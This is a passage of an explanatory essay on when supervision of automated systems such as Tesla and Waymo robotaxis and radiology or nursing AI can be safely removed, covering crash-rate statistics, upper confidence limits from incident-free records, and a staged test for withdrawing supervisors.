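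This can make a supervised crash rate misleading as software improves. In an invented example, a system makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles and drivers stop 98 of them, leaving 2 crashes. An update cuts the errors to 20. A driver who covers 12,000 miles a year now meets one about every four years, and drivers have grown so used to smooth trips that they stop only 16 of the 20. The supervised crash rate has doubled to 4 per million miles, even though the software makes a fifth as many dangerous errors. An evaluator therefore can't assume that supervisors will keep catching the same share of errors.

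### When AI takes the easy scans

Radiologists may change their decisions when a program removes the easy cases. For example, a radiologist working alone might recall 40 women for further tests from 1,000 mammograms, 6 of which show cancer. If a program first clears 600 of the healthy women, cancer becomes two and a half times as common among the scans she reads. If she still recalls 4%, she will recall only 16 of the remaining 400 women and may miss a cancer she would have caught before. If seeing suspicious images more often makes her more cautious, she may recall 60. Stratifying and weighting both assume that her error rate on hard scans stays the same when the easy ones are removed, which may not be true here.

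Advice from a program can shift decisions much more. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. They rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10, with and without an AI prediction of whether the patient would need emergency attention. Compared with their performance without AI, participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A drop of more than 100% apparently means participants were more concerned about the non-emergency patients than about the emergencies.

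The algorithm's bad predictions led participants to get some cases wrong that they found easy on their own. So a hospital can't use a nurse's error rate when working alone to estimate how many of the algorithm's mistakes she will catch. Nearly all the participants were students, and experienced nurses might resist bad advice better. The researchers developed the testing method that they recommend in the article, but that wouldn't explain so large an effect.

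### Fourteen crashes in Austin

Tesla's robotaxis in Austin are a useful case for judging the removal of supervisors, because the company began with safety monitors and later took them out of some cars.

Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, counts 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or 17.5 per million miles. Tesla counts its driverless miles only from 22 January, so nearly all of the cars in Gioino's count probably had monitors aboard. The rate leaves out any crashes those monitors prevented, so it understates how often the software would crash without them.

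But the comparison with human drivers is too harsh. Gioino's "four times worse" comes from Tesla's estimate that an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, or about 3.5 in 800,000 miles. A second comparison uses a human rate of one crash every 500,000 miles, which Gioino attributes to NHTSA, and makes the robotaxis more than eight times worse. Yet the robotaxi crashes include backing into objects at 1 and 2 mph and a collision with a bus while the Tesla was stopped. Many people would never report such bumps, and IIHS estimates that about half of all human crashes go unreported.

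Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, the full study behind the IIHS summary, offer a way to correct for this. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged that only 22% were crashes a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. They also found that human drivers in the Austin area had 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles on roads other than freeways, or about 2.8 per 800,000 miles.

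If 22% of Tesla's 14 crashes were serious enough to report, about 3 would count, which is close to the human figure. The number could well be higher, because NHTSA raised its reporting thresholds in June 2025 and no longer collects many of the trivial incidents included in the older data. Outsiders can't count the serious crashes because Tesla redacts the descriptions. The 14 crashes therefore don't show that the supervised robotaxis were four times worse than people, and certainly not that the software without its monitors was as good as people.

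### What zero incidents can show

In July 2026 Tesla's head of AI claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", as Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, reports. A record with no events still allows an upper limit on the rate. If incidents happen independently at a rate of *r* per million miles, the chance of none in *m* million miles is e^(−*rm*). Setting that chance to 5% gives

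95% upper limit = 3.0 / *m*

For 0.38 million miles, the upper limit is 7.9 incidents per million miles. People driving Teslas by hand have about 0.5 major collisions per million miles, though a major collision is a different event from a "notable" incident, a term nobody outside Tesla can define. But even an event ten times as common as those collisions, at 5 per million miles, would have a 15% chance of not happening in 380,000 miles. The July claim therefore can't establish that notable incidents are rare.

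Tesla has since published a longer record. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the fleet had passed one million unsupervised miles by 3 September. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) reports that it had reached 3.1 million by 18 October, with nobody injured, no airbags fired and no pedestrian or cyclist hit. Tesla also estimated how many such collisions human drivers would have had over the same distance.

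| Event | Tesla's estimate for human drivers | Chance of none at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with an injury | 9.1 | 0.01% |
| Collision with an airbag deployment | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0.52 | 59% |

The first two rows are evidence in Tesla's favour if its estimates for human drivers are right. The pedestrian and cyclist figure provides almost no evidence, because average human drivers would more likely than not have had a clean record too.

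People driving Teslas by hand are a stricter comparison for airbag collisions. On urban collector roads they had 0.76 per million miles, or 2.4 over this distance. A fleet with that rate would have a 9% chance of having none, so the record doesn't yet show that the robotaxis do better than people driving Teslas on those roads.

The injury count also depends on Tesla's definition, which covers only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla therefore left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone went to hospital. That exclusion is reasonable for judging how the robotaxi drove, but the human estimate has to follow the same rule. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists a less clear case from September, when a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a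 rider claimed to have sought medical care. If a monitor was aboard, the case falls outside Tesla's driverless count.

Remote staff can still catch errors. Tesla counts collisions that happened while a remote operator was helping or had taken control. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, finds five remote interventions in NHTSA's latest crash reports. Those reports leave out interventions that prevented a crash.

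Tesla also chooses where the cars go. Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026) describes them as serving small parts of most of their cities, mainly at low speed and away from motorways. Austin accounts for 68% of the driverless miles. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reports 113,000 miles driven in rain. No airbags deployed in those miles, but the distance is so short that the upper limit for rain alone is about 27 deployments per million miles.

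AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crash reports in NHTSA data, with a median speed of 1 mph before the crash and none on a highway. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026) gives the top speed in those reports as 29 mph. Tesla also tests its Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, with human drivers in other cities, and one of those cars crashed at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway. NHTSA files crashes in these human-driven tests under Level 2, so the robotaxi reports leave out this faster driving.

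### Waymo's fifty million driverless miles

The study by Teoh and colleagues is much stronger evidence about a driverless system. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024 with nobody at the wheel to take over. The researchers compared 64 crashes that they judged to be reportable, or possibly reportable, with police-reported human crashes in the same urban areas. They left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not then operate.

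| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

The overall ratio is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40. The Austin rate comes from only two crashes. Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in Phoenix and San Francisco than people did, so the overall ratio could be misleading. Applying each area's human rate to Waymo's miles there gives 192 expected crashes. Waymo had 64, a ratio of 0.33, so the mix of cities hardly affects the result.

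The definition of a crash matters far more. The reports list 372 crashes on public roads involving driverless Waymo cars, or 7.4 per million miles. Dividing that by the human rate, as the press comparison did for Tesla, would put Waymo's crash rate at 1.8 times that of people. Counting only the 25 crashes that the researchers were sure a person would have reported gives a ratio of about 0.12.

Teoh and colleagues consider their count conservative, partly because many of the crashes they counted had no recorded police involvement. That argument is weak, because by their own percentages the police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, slightly more than the 159 they counted as reportable. Still, Waymo's advantage would vanish only if about 128 of the 308 driverless crashes they left out should have been counted, which seems unlikely.

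Differences within each city remain. Nearly half of Waymo's counted crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human ones. The human data for San Francisco also cover Oakland and other places outside Waymo's service area. Waymo uses remote assistance too, and hasn't published how often its cars need it. The 81% difference in injuries in Waymo's favour needs extra care because about half of the cars in the 64 crashes were empty.

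The results apply to Waymo's cars in those places and years. They don't show that another company's cars, or even Waymo's on freeways, would do as well without a driver.

### A test for removing supervision

A company that wants to remove its supervisors should work through these steps in order, because a gap in one undermines those after it.

1. **Test representative cases.** The company first lists the roads, hours and weather in which the system will work alone, then assigns supervised trips across all of them. Supervisors may take over for safety but may not choose the routes. If rain accounts for too few miles to judge, the first unsupervised cars should stay off the road when it rains. In a hospital, the random audit of handed-over scans serves the same purpose.

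2. **Count every intervention.** To the actual crashes, reviewers add every rescue that they judge necessary, whether by someone in the car or by remote staff. A system with no crashes and 40 necessary rescues hasn't passed.

3. **Put a limit on the remaining uncertainty.** Before seeing the results, the company and its regulator agree on the highest acceptable rate for each kind of harm. The upper limit of the estimate, not the estimate itself, must fall below it. To show fewer than 0.5 airbag collisions per million miles, a fleet would need 6 million miles with none, or 9.5 million with one. The limit should also allow for doubtful judgements about which rescues were necessary. Deaths are too rare to settle this way. At the human rate in the Waymo study, a fleet would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it does better, so the decision has to rest partly on less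 severe crashes.

4. **Withdraw supervision in stages.** The first stage might use a few cars in one district, chosen at random from a larger fleet that keeps its supervisors, so that the two groups drive in the same conditions. The upper limit from one stage helps set the size of the next. After 380,000 clean miles, an upper limit of 7.9 per million meant that Tesla's next 620,000 miles could plausibly have brought about 5 notable incidents. Waymo's distance grew slowly at first. It drove 0.85 million driverless miles in 2021 and 2022 with one police-reportable crash, too few to rule out the human rate. By the end of 2023 it had 17 such crashes in 10 million miles, which put the upper limit at about 2.6 per million, well below the human rate. It drove another 40 million miles in 2024. A hospital could start by letting its program report a random tenth of the scans on which it is most confident,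 with a radiologist rereading them the next day, soon enough to call a patient back.

5. **Fix the stopping rules in advance.** Suppose the acceptable rate is 0.5 airbag collisions per million miles and a stage lasts 2 million miles. The company could agree to bring supervisors back at the fourth collision. A system exactly at the acceptable rate would have about a 2% chance of triggering the rule, while one five times worse would trigger it 73% of the time. Since that still leaves a bad system a fair chance of getting through, a single severe crash should also pause the stage for review. So should dangerous behaviour without a crash, such as the alleged speeding near schools that TecnoAndroid reports NHTSA is examining in Tesla's robotaxis. A major software update should send the system back to an earlier stage. The company also has to keep enough trained supervisors in practice to return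 at short notice, because people who haven't supervised for a year may catch fewer errors than the old records suggest.
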